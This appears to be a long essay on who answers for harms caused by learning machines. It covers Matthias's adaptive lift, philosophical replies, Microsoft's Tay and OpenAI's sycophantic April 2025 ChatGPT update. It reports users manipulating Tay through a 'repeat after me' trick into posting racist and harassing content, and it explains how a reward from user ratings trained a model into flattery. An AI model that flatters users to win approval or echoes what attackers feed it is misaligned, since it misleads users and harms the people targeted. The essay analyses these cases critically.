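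This shows that a learning lift must make some mistakes, but not that any of them must be serious. A designer could add a fixed rule that any call unanswered for three minutes takes priority over whatever the system has learned. The lift would still explore and annoy people, but it would not leave anyone on the 34th floor for half an hour unless it broke down. Similarly, a fixed limit on the robot dog's indoor speed would protect the child. Matthias's argument applies much better to small errors than to the serious ones he uses to illustrate it.

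### One hundred poor trips a day

An example with invented numbers shows what the designer can and cannot foresee. Suppose the lifts make 10,000 trips a day and explore on 1% of them, and every exploratory trip is poor. The designer should expect 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 poor trips a day. If each trip has the same independent chance of being exploratory, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so on roughly 19 days out of 20 there will be between 80 and 120 poor trips.

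She can work this out before the first passenger gets in, but she can't say which trips will be poor. For any one trip, the odds are 99 to 1 that it won't be poor. Yet an office worker who takes four trips a day on 250 days a year should expect about ten poor ones, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 23,000.

The designer may have a good reason to accept these trips. If a poor trip takes 40 seconds longer on average, exploration adds about 67 minutes a day to passengers' total travel time. If what the system learns saves two seconds on each of the other 9,900 trips, passengers save five and a half hours in total. Nearly everyone gains a little, but a few people, whom nobody chose, each lose more time than the others gain.

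In a footnote, Matthias considers whether it matters that she foresaw the kind of error but not the particular one. He admits that makers can predict the behaviour of such machines statistically, for example, that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. But he writes that such a figure does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

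He is right that the figure of 100 poor trips does not show that anyone is to blame for one particular trip at 9.40 on a Tuesday. But the designer chose the 1% exploration rate. She could have chosen half a percent, which would have meant about 50 poor trips and slower learning, or allowed exploration only at night. She controls the rate as fully as an engineer controls anything, and it is reasonable to expect her to defend her choice.

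One of Matthias's own examples also supports this view. Software looks for lung cancer in microscope images where no senior pathologist is available. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers, which means it raises more false alarms, and these can be costly and frightening for patients. Matthias thinks the programmer has done the best he could and is not responsible for a false alarm, as long as the software's limits are clearly known in advance. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the programmer chose the error rate and chose it well, so a programmer who chose badly would presumably not have this defence.

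### Releasing the machine is a choice

Many critics answer that the maker or user loses control only after a decision they fully controlled, to release the machine or switch it on. According to Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), if a responsibility gap ever appears, it will be because people decided to trust a learning program without knowing how it would behave and to do without rules about who answers for it, not because the technology is complex.

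Matthias anticipates this in another footnote, where he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. The maker's responsibility for selling the lifts is separate from who caused the half-hour wait, but it is nearly all that matters in deciding whether anybody has something to answer for.

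*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, develops the reply with the example of a driver who has epilepsy. He has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but he knew a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that people can be responsible for an event they did not control if they helped cause it, made their own decision and knew enough about what might follow.

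The same reasoning applies to someone who uses a self-driving car or a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. Neither can predict when or where an accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are limited and familiar. A user who has not thought about them should have. The chapter argues only that AI does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and accepts that one may still arise where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

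It calls the user the most obvious culprit, which seems wrong for the robot dog. The parents may know that the dog learns, but its makers are far better able to guess that a machine rewarded for saving its battery might start to run.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing something might go wrong does not make a person responsible when it does. A traveller who knows that robbers might attack him on holiday is not responsible for a robbery if he took sensible precautions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the traveller is the victim, while the epileptic driver put someone else in danger. Still, it shows that the driver example leaves out why the risk counts against him, which is that it was unreasonable. If his medication had prevented seizures for years and his doctor had told him it was safe to drive, most people would feel sorry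 for him.

If that is right, anyone who carelessly chose to release a machine is responsible for the harm that results. But if everyone took proper care and the harm happened anyway, perhaps nobody is to blame, as with the technician and the Mars vehicle. Matthias's problem would then be an old one that learning machines will make more common.

Some recent proposals try to find a responsible person even then. Gong (2025) looks for people who freely did something that put the situation beyond control and who expected to benefit from doing so. Here that means the company that sold the lift, and perhaps the owner who bought it. Gong holds that in theory every responsibility gap contains at least one such person. Such a person is harder to find if a charity gives away diagnostic software and gains nothing from it.

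Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke hold users responsible. In their view, a machine has no right of its own to act freely because it cannot respect anyone else's rights. They argue that it acts on a right its user lends it, so the user answers for what it does. They expect this to make users careful and, indirectly, to push companies to build safer machines. But with the lift, the person pressing the button is the one who gets stranded, so the theory would presumably have to count the building's owner as the user.

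Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also think that people can be blamed for deciding to deploy a machine. A manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on the road, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, could and should have known better. They are less sure about blaming the developers, who have less say in such decisions. A gatekeeper needs the power to stop a deployment as well as the duty to do so, and this reply puts most of the responsibility on those who had that power. Engineers without it may still have to answer for other things, such as the limits they built in and what they told their managers.

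### Whether a gap would matter

It may not matter very much if some accidents are nobody's fault. The Cambridge chapter discusses two purposes of holding people responsible: preventing the next harm and showing respect for the victim. A programmer can often prevent a repeat by correcting the system, even if nobody deserves punishment, and a funeral can honour someone who has died. The philosopher Peter Königs also argues that such gaps in responsibility need not be a problem.

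Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no more sense to speak of a responsibility gap that bothers nobody than of a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mostly an argument about words. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give more practical reasons to worry. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to take care, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. If the company told the injured child's parents only that it had updated the dog, they would probably want to know more.

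### Taking responsibility without being to blame

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), the philosopher Trystan Goetze accepts that perhaps nobody is to blame for what an autonomous machine does, but argues that its builders still have duties to the victims. The paper starts from a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it and may have done nothing wrong, but they are still expected to apologise, check whether the cousin is hurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

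Goetze calls the parents' connection with the act "moral entanglement". It arises where nobody can say exactly how far one person's agency extends into the behaviour of someone or something else. The parents shaped the child who acted. Dog owners are in a similar position, and so is a lorry driver who, in the philosopher Bernard Williams's example, runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be a strange person if he felt no worse than a bystander.

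Computing professionals become entangled with a learning machine because their intentions are built into it. They choose the data and the score, adjust the settings and judge when the training is complete. They are also usually best able to anticipate harm and correct the machine afterwards. If the lift strands someone, its engineers should apologise, explain what happened as well as they can, and change the system or the way they build such systems. Depending on the harm, they may also owe compensation or have to give up that line of work. By the same reasoning, they may take some credit when the machine works well.

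Goetze thinks other answers do not address the question. Strict liability makes someone pay but does not explain what they owe morally. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot feel or understand blame, and retraining it is more like training a dog than blaming a person. Professional codes state that engineers should take responsibility without explaining why it should fall on them, which may be one reason computing professionals have been slow to accept it.

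This is the most useful reply for engineers, because it gives them something to do when the search for a culprit fails. But Goetze holds that the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, so an engineer who is proud of the work would owe the victims more than a colleague who does it only for the salary. That rewards indifference. It would be better if the duty depended on how much each engineer shaped the machine.

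It is also unclear how a large company takes responsibility in Goetze's sense. If forty engineers worked on the lift, the executive does not need an apology from each of them. A spokesman who has never seen the lift would be apologising only because it is his job, and the people who could explain the machine may have left. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* considers whether certain people could take responsibility just by declaring that they do. Goetze's duties apply whether or not anyone makes such a declaration, so an engineer who refuses to make one may commit a second wrong, separate from the accident.

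### Four gaps in place of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias treated several problems as one. "Responsibility" has many meanings, and a learning machine may interfere with one kind without affecting another. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which the lift can illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise with the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and nobody could have predicted the long wait |
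| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to each other | The engineers cannot tell the building's manager why the lifts ignored the 34th floor |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | The tower is a town hall, and the supplier keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers look only at the average wait and never at the longest one |

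Matthias's argument concerns the first gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call him a "fatalist" for presenting it as new and impossible to solve. Large bureaucracies caused harms that were nobody's fault long before machines could learn, and learning adds to this old problem by making systems less predictable and harder to understand. The first gap can also exist without the others. An engineer who deserves no blame for the half-hour wait can still explain how the system learns, and could have thought about long waits before anyone suffered one.

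The fourth gap matters most to a gatekeeper because it exists before any accident. It can arise in two ways. Some people don't see that they have a duty, like a manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its harmful effects are not her concern. Others know their duty but lack the training or the strength to resist pressure from superiors. Volkswagen's objectors fit neither description very well, because they saw the problem and said so but lacked authority.

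Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise people who think the problem needs no new answer. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, for example, compare learning machines with bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept some harms that nobody is to blame for if the machines reduced the overall risk, limited the risk to each person and failed as rarely as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some such harms are acceptable. But they argue that if engineers decide how safe a machine must be, they may in good faith clear themselves of blame by a standard that the public would reject. They note that, for a similar reason, courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions.

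Making the software easier to explain would help only partly, because an expert might reconstruct the lift's decision a month later, too late for anyone to have prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want someone to understand the machine well enough to answer for it, but they also want designers to plan the whole system of people and machines so that it responds to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. In the tower, a caretaker who can override the lifts might help the executive more than a better explanation of the network.

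### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

When many people build a machine, each may feel responsible for only a small part of what it does. A group of computing professionals and ethicists began writing a reply to this in March 2010. By 2012 more than 50 people from nine countries had signed the result, known as "The Rules". Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, set out the 27th version, which comes to this:

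1. Anyone who helps to design, build or release a computing artifact bears moral responsibility for it and for the effects that could be foreseen, and shares that responsibility with its other makers and with those who knowingly use it.
2. One person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people become involved.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use.
4. Makers and users act responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to consider the people, customs and institutions around the artifact.
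5. Makers, promoters and evaluators must not deceive users about the artifact or its foreseeable effects.

Under the second rule, shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game". When more people share a debt, each owes less, but sharing blame often doesn't reduce it for each person. If ten people push a stranger's car off a cliff, nobody thinks that each has done only a tenth of a wrong. Likewise, the engineer who chose the exploration rate is no less responsible for it because a colleague left out the three-minute limit.

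When many people are responsible for a failure, it is also easy to conclude wrongly that nobody is. The Cambridge chapter gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, on March 6, 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had failed to check them, and the ship's design had several weaknesses. It was hard to establish who was responsible for what, but there were clearly people to hold responsible.

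The Rules hold people responsible only for effects they could reasonably have foreseen. What they could have foreseen is the point in dispute, so the Rules do not refute Matthias. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, apply the Rules to automated vehicles and admit that nobody has settled what a designer should foresee, especially in a new technology. For example, drivers may panic or trust the system too much, and cars from rival makers must interact.

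As a remedy, Borenstein and colleagues propose requiring companies to show in test-track trials, before any deployment, that their cars will not make the roads less safe, much as drug makers must test their products before selling them. Design engineers would share responsibility for those trials, even under pressure from managers. The philosopher Richard De George, who wrote about the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a dangerously placed fuel tank, held that engineers should not generally have to challenge managers' decisions, but Borenstein and colleagues reject this view.

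Trials of this kind would let engineers foresee more and so make it harder for them to plead ignorance. Trials of an adaptive lift would have to continue after installation, because the system that passed will change. An engineer who keeps no record of the longest waits may later say truthfully that he did not know about them, but that is a poor excuse if he could easily have looked.

### Recent replies and AI agents

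Some recent philosophers think the word "gap" is misleading. Kiener (2025) argues that harm caused by AI typically leaves an abundance of responsible people. For the lift, these might include the designer who set the exploration rate, the manager who approved the sale, the owner who bought the system and a caretaker who ignored complaints. The difficulty is working out what each of them owes. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that a gap around AI reduces either to the old problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can itself be responsible.

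*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, see the debate as continuing an older dispute about what responsibility is, and in particular about the importance of reactions such as resentment. That would help explain why the two sides so often misunderstand each other. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about deserving resentment will find many more gaps than someone who thinks it is mainly about owing an explanation.

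Matthias's original argument has returned in the discussion of AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions toward a goal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to crime. The paper argues that an agent cannot be legally responsible, because it is not a legal person and has no intent, and that its developer cannot be responsible either, because the developer cannot predict what it will do. An agent might therefore commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. The lift example shows why the conclusion about the developer does not follow. A developer who cannot predict the particular crime may still know that agents with certain powers sometimes misuse them, and may have chosen to grant those powers anyway.

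Ordinary people may not see a responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research by Noh in which laypeople divided responsibility among the humans and the AI involved. Their judgments don't prove that the division is fair, but a company that says "nobody is responsible" should not expect the public to agree.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), like Porter and colleagues, distinguishes having to answer for something from being to blame for it. The person on whose behalf an agent acts must be able to explain and justify the priorities she gave it. In one example, an agent turns down requests for supervision to protect more urgent commitments. Its user may justify this by showing that the priorities were right, or offer an excuse, admitting that she should have given such requests a different priority from routine ones. The question of blame remains open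 only if she can do neither.

The lift's designer could answer in the same way. She might justify the 100 poor trips by the hours that passengers save, but she would find it harder to justify not limiting the longest wait. She might not have to answer to anyone, though. Matthias told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". The executive on the 34th floor can ask the lift company for an explanation, but he cannot make it give one.

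## Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the public in 2016

Microsoft's Tay was a chatbot, a program that holds conversations, and it had the manner of an American woman of about 19. Microsoft released it on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it offline 16 hours later because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Some of the people Tay learned from wanted it to misbehave, whereas the passengers in Matthias's imagined lift wanted the lift to work.

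### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft said it had built Tay "to experiment with and conduct research on conversational understanding", in a statement quoted by IFLScience. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that Tay learned patterns of speech from anonymised public data and from material by professional comedians. Microsoft also gave it prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014. Once online, Tay kept learning from the messages Twitter users sent it.

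Some users asked Tay about race and politics. Others found that it would post whatever they typed after the words "repeat after me", which Walker (2016) called a poorly conceived piece of programming. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) recounts that people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan told each other how to use the trick.

Tay also produced offensive posts without it. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up". New America points out that the software knew nothing about the event. It could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and connect it with words from its training and from Twitter. Tay also insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer who was already a target of online harassment.

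Microsoft deleted some of the worst posts before it withdrew the bot. A week later Tay came back online, by accident according to the company, and Microsoft soon had to remove it again.

The public does not know whether engineers built the repeating function or Tay acquired it. If engineers built it, the posts it produced did not result from learning, and a tester could have found the problem quickly. Nobody supplied the words for Tay's answer about the Holocaust, so that answer is better evidence of the trouble with software that learns.

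### What Microsoft took responsibility for

On March 24 a Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that Tay's behaviour resulted from "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that Microsoft had added a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He said the company had prepared for many types of abuse but overlooked this one, and that it took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

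WNIJ (2016), an Illinois public radio station, called the apology unsatisfying because Microsoft took responsibility only for its lack of foresight. That is still more than many companies admit. The apology's larger weakness is that Lee did not explain what the vulnerability was or what the tests had covered, so outsiders cannot judge whether the testing was careless.

Lee also offered a defence. Microsoft had based Tay on its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, which already had about 40 million users, and wanted to know whether such a bot would be as captivating in a very different culture. He wrote that developers could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that they often had to do this in public. But Quinn, who was harmed by one of those mistakes, had not agreed to take part.

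### Why ignorance might be no excuse

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, reject Lee's defence. They argue that learning software, by which they mean only adaptive systems that keep changing in use, always has a vulnerability of the kind that Tay's attackers found, and that its developers know this before they release it. In their view, Microsoft may not have been able to foresee this particular attack, but it should have expected that Tay might behave in ways the company had not predicted, and reduced that risk beforehand rather than only reacting by taking the bot offline.

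Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf had been making this case for years. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), they asked whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. They imagined a table that controls everything the program does. A user sees only the behaviour, which may look like free choice, while the designer also knows about the table. If the program cannot alter its table, the designer bears full responsibility. Even if the program can alter the whole table, they concluded, the designer "retains strong moral responsibility". They added that buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys the program share the duty to avoid harm, and that not knowing how it will eventually behave is an ethical lapse.

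Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011), in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, asked what developers must do if their programs are to deserve trust. People trust a program because it has behaved well before, but that record is a poor guide if the program has since rewritten itself, perhaps several times during one conversation. Testing before release helps little, because the program may modify even its own safeguards. Some developers wanted adaptable programs because they would seem more human. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf preferred programs to be "boringly predictable" and wanted developers to restrict self-modifying code in almost all situations.

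In 2017 Wolf and his colleagues summed up their position by adapting the proverb that ignorance of the law is no excuse, writing that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse either. The proverb doesn't help them much, because lawyers traditionally pair it with another, that ignorance of fact does excuse, and what a program will do next is a matter of fact. Their argument is stronger without it, because a developer, like the driver with epilepsy, can be to blame for running an unreasonable risk without knowing what harm will follow. Matthias argues that the unpredictability of such programs creates a responsibility gap, but they treat it as the reason to blame the developer.

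### Four demands

Wolf and colleagues then set out what developers and lawmakers should do about learning software that deals directly with the public:

1. **Control what it learns from at first.** Microsoft should have chosen the conversations that Tay received, used volunteers, changed one thing at a time and recorded the effects, as in any other scientific experiment.
2. **Protect the public by law, and set up review boards.** Universities have boards that examine research on people before it begins. Wolf and his colleagues think such a board would probably have objected to Tay, and they want something similar for all learning software that interacts with the public.
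3. **Be open about what nobody knows.** A review board needs every detail of the system, and above all an account of what its makers do not understand about it.
4. **Test more and add safeguards.** Learning software needs more filtering, more safety features and a longer wait before release than other software.

The paper's argument for review boards is that developers and enthusiasts are too close to a product to decide what risk other people should run. One example it gives is a Tesla driver who died in 2016 when the car's autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The autopilot was not learning software in the paper's sense, but it exposed the lorry driver to a risk that only the Tesla driver had chosen.

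A university board would need changes to serve this purpose. It mainly protects people who take part in a study, but Quinn was a bystander, and under American rules such boards should not consider the long-range social effects of applying what the research discovers. "All learning software" is also far too broad, since it would include thermostats that copy a household's habits and spam filters that adapt to one person's mail. Approving all of these would leave a board little time for chatbots like Tay, so it would need some threshold, such as whether the software can publish messages about strangers.

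### Whether "expect the unexpected" helps an engineer

An engineer cannot test for a surprise without some idea of what it might be. Taken alone, the advice to expect one applies equally to every adaptive system. XiaoIce also learned, and Neff and Nagy report that it was by all accounts better behaved, yet by this principle releasing it was just as wrong. Wolf and his colleagues might accept that, since they like boring programs, but a rule that prohibits both bots does not help engineers tell a dangerous one from a fairly safe one.

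The advice becomes useful if the engineer lists what the machine can do instead of trying to guess what users will do. Tay could post in public, at any hour, about any named person, and comment on any picture. Each of these abilities has a worst case, and the engineer can limit the ability without knowing how an attacker would exploit it. Microsoft could have restricted Tay to private replies to people who wrote to it, and prevented it from naming anyone else. Tay would have been less fun, but its worst messages would have reached only the people who prompted them.

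Microsoft could also have easily foreseen this attack. Neff and Nagy cite research from 2001 in which people tended to dominate chatbots and be rude to them, and Twitter's problems with harassment were notorious. The designer Caroline Sinders, whom they quote, called a bot that users can teach to be racist a "design flaw". Quinn wrote that engineers who did not ask how a product could be used to hurt someone had failed. Tay's prepared answers about Eric Garner suggest that Microsoft had partly considered this. XiaoIce's good record should not have reassured Microsoft much, because the Chinese networks were less public and, as New America notes, speech there was more restricted. Tay is an easier case than Wolf and his colleagues make it, because its developers were ignorant of something they could have found out.

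Wolf and colleagues recommend the approach of Candid, a social network of the time, as a more responsible way to learn about language. Its software learned to score users' posts and held back those that were too negative, but it never wrote anything. A mistake would harm only the person whose post it blocked, and that person could revise the post or perhaps appeal. This is certainly safer, but software that only sorts other people's messages would probably not learn to hold a conversation, which was what Microsoft wanted.

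### Reading 96,000 tweets

Wolf and his colleagues consider human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours, the minimum that professionals should do. They claim that with such monitoring the public would have seen none of the offensive posts, and the attackers would have had no audience and would not have known whether they had corrupted the bot.

This works only if a person approves each tweet before it appears. According to New America, Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. If a reviewer needs ten seconds to read a tweet and the message it answers, she can check six a minute. Microsoft would have needed about 17 reviewers at a time, or 34 people working eight-hour shifts. The total of about 267 hours of work would have been a small expense for a company of its size.

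The reviewers would not have caught everything. Tay once repeated a white supremacist slogan known as the "fourteen words" at a user's request, and a reviewer who had never heard of it might have let it through. If 5% of the tweets were offensive and the reviewers missed one in fifty of those, the public would still have seen 96 offensive tweets. Blocking tweets also would not have stopped Tay from learning from the attackers' messages, so somebody would have had to filter those as well.

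A method that took less work would have prevented most of the damage. On the same assumption, one person reading six randomly chosen tweets a minute would have found an offensive one after about 20 tweets, or a little over three minutes. By then Tay would have posted about 17 offensive tweets. The reviewer would have needed the power to switch Tay off, or a colleague nearby who had it. Wolf and colleagues say it is unclear how closely Microsoft was watching and whether it acted because of the tweets or the outcry.

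Reviewers cannot read every conversation a successful chatbot has. XiaoIce had held more than 10 billion by 2016. But a company decides how fast a new bot grows, and Microsoft could have started Tay with a few hundred users and admitted more only as reviewers found less to object to.

### Users who set out to corrupt it

Microsoft was right that some users behaved badly, and much of the press agreed. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) examined 56 news stories from 13 online newspapers and found that 40% held Twitter users responsible and only 17% held Microsoft responsible. A third described Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that abusers had harmed, while 12% counted women or ethnic and religious minorities among the victims. This pattern suits Microsoft, but the sample is small and the outlets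 were chosen for their readership in Spain.

Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, gives two reasons why one might judge the designers leniently. Rules of politeness vary between cultures and situations, so nobody could program them all in advance, and preventing a bot from learning bad things may also prevent it from learning good ones. But it is also difficult to blame the people who taught the bot. It may be impossible to discover where it learned something, thousands of people may each have contributed a little, and some may not have known that it was learning from them. Scherer expected the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption.

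Another defence compares the bot to a tool, since nobody blames the makers of Photoshop for the pictures people create with it. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, answers that Microsoft ran one bot and invited everyone to talk to it, rather than selling a kit for users to build their own, so Tay was strictly Microsoft's creation and responsibility. Bryson nevertheless praised the company for owning up. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues that a designed agent can itself be responsible for what it does. That argument could hardly help Microsoft, since Tay had no understanding of the Holocaust and was therefore a poor candidate for blame.

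Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that everyone who dealt with Tay shares responsibility, but that only those who developed and deployed it must account for its actions. They hold that users answer for their own messages and not for Tay's. This seems too lenient toward a user who got Tay to post a slogan by typing it after "repeat after me". That user chose every word, and is as responsible for the post as if he had published it himself. The view is more convincing for posts that Tay put together from thousands of conversations.

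Neither kind of user reduces Microsoft's responsibility. Its filters were supposed to deal with malicious users, so the users' malice cannot excuse the filters' failure, just as a hotel without locks cannot excuse itself by blaming the thief. Most of the attackers were also anonymous and scattered, and none of them could have switched Tay off.

### What has become of the demands

Controlled learning is now common, though in most cases no law requires it. Large chatbots now typically stop learning when they are released, so one user's insults do not change what the next user reads. The company may use conversations to train later versions, but it can filter them first.

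A fixed model can still imitate what it is shown. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on X (formerly Twitter). xAI blamed an update that, for 16 hours, had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* criticizes the press for treating this as something Grok had done by itself, which spared Musk from having to explain it.

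Official review of learning software exists only for some uses and in some countries. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies testing certain "high-risk" systems on people in real conditions to get an authority's approval and, as a rule, the participants' informed consent. A chatbot that tells jokes is not on the high-risk list, so Tay would have needed neither. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve in advance a plan for how the AI in a medical device may change after sale. In guidance reissued in August 2025, the agency asks makers to describe each planned change and how they will test it. This is close to what Wolf and his colleagues wanted, but only for medicine. China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, though political content is one of the assessment's main subjects.

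American law still requires review boards chiefly for research that the federal government funds and for trials of drugs and medical devices. A company could run another chatbot like Tay without consulting a review board. Outside assessors have access to some AI companies only because those companies allow it.

Openness has improved in one respect. New America complained that Microsoft had identified Tay's training material only as "public data". Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Neither law requires developers to list what they don't understand about their own models. In *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, a talk for the ACM's ethics committee, Gotterbarn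 and Wolf (2020) mocked makers who assure the public that their systems have passed every test but refuse to show the tests because they are proprietary.

Extra testing has made the most progress. The AAAI's code requires makers to reassess unpredictable systems often or not deploy them. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reported the same rule in the ACM's code, but a professional code cannot stop a company from releasing a system. The AI Act legally requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to have testers attack them deliberately, which the leading companies were already doing. A longer wait before release has made the least progress. Neither European nor American law sets a minimum period for testing a chatbot, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not.

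## The ChatGPT update of April 2025, released despite testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Some of its expert testers had sensed before the release that something was wrong. ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o. Unlike Tay, this model changed only when OpenAI released a new version, so the company could examine each version first.

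OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explains how the company trained and tested the update and why it went ahead. Outsiders cannot check most of it, but OpenAI admits a good deal. "Sycophancy" here means agreeing with users or praising them when they need correcting. According to OpenAI, the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

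### How several scores shape one model

The update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024. To make an update, OpenAI's engineers start with a model already trained on a huge amount of text. They train it further on examples of good answers written by people or other models. Then they give it prompts, score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

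The scores come from several reward signals, which may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The engineers choose the signals and how much weight each one gets.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

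An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of *w*, the honest reply leads by

(0.8 − 0.6) − *w*(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2 − 0.4*w*.

The honest reply wins as long as *w* is below 0.5. Above that, training favours flattery, although nobody has touched the main signal.

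The same sum shows why testing each change separately may not help. With *w* at 0.4, the honest reply still leads by 0.04. If another change, perhaps to how the model uses its memory of earlier conversations, reduces the honest reply's lead by 0.05, that change alone leaves a comfortable lead of 0.15. Together, the two changes put the flattering reply ahead by 0.01, and training then rewards it repeatedly. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It said that changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial, but may in combination have led the model to favour flattery.

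Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, adds that when a model is trained on several rewards, it learns to exploit the simplest one. Pleasing a user is presumably easier than answering correctly.

### What Meta learned from hearts

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to each training goal, but researchers at Meta published theirs for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can give replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so they trained a separate model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

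In a trial with real users, the version trained with a middle weight on hearts earned 9.7% more of them than the version trained with no weight on hearts, and the version with the highest weight earned 28% more. Both scored worse on safety, and helpfulness fell further as the weight rose. The replies also became bubblier, and when training put too much weight on hearts, the model repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The prediction model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since people rarely like being refused.

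Han and colleagues still think companies should use such ratings. The usual alternative is to pay trained annotators to judge replies by written guidelines, but annotators may not want what ordinary users want. This is a fair point, and a thumbs-down often does mean a reply went wrong. Their results support giving ratings a small weight and balancing them with strong signals, and they preferred the middle version.

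People's liking for flattery is also less clear than the April episode suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In one, made by Anthropic, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, a collection from five countries, the difference almost disappeared. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

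Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, was less reassuring. When users there made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer to similar claims lost slightly more often than it won. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most like ChatGPT users pressing a button. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whom Lambert quotes, suspected that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. The collections differ in other ways, so they cannot prove him right, but a company can easily have some replies judged by someone who didn't write the prompt.

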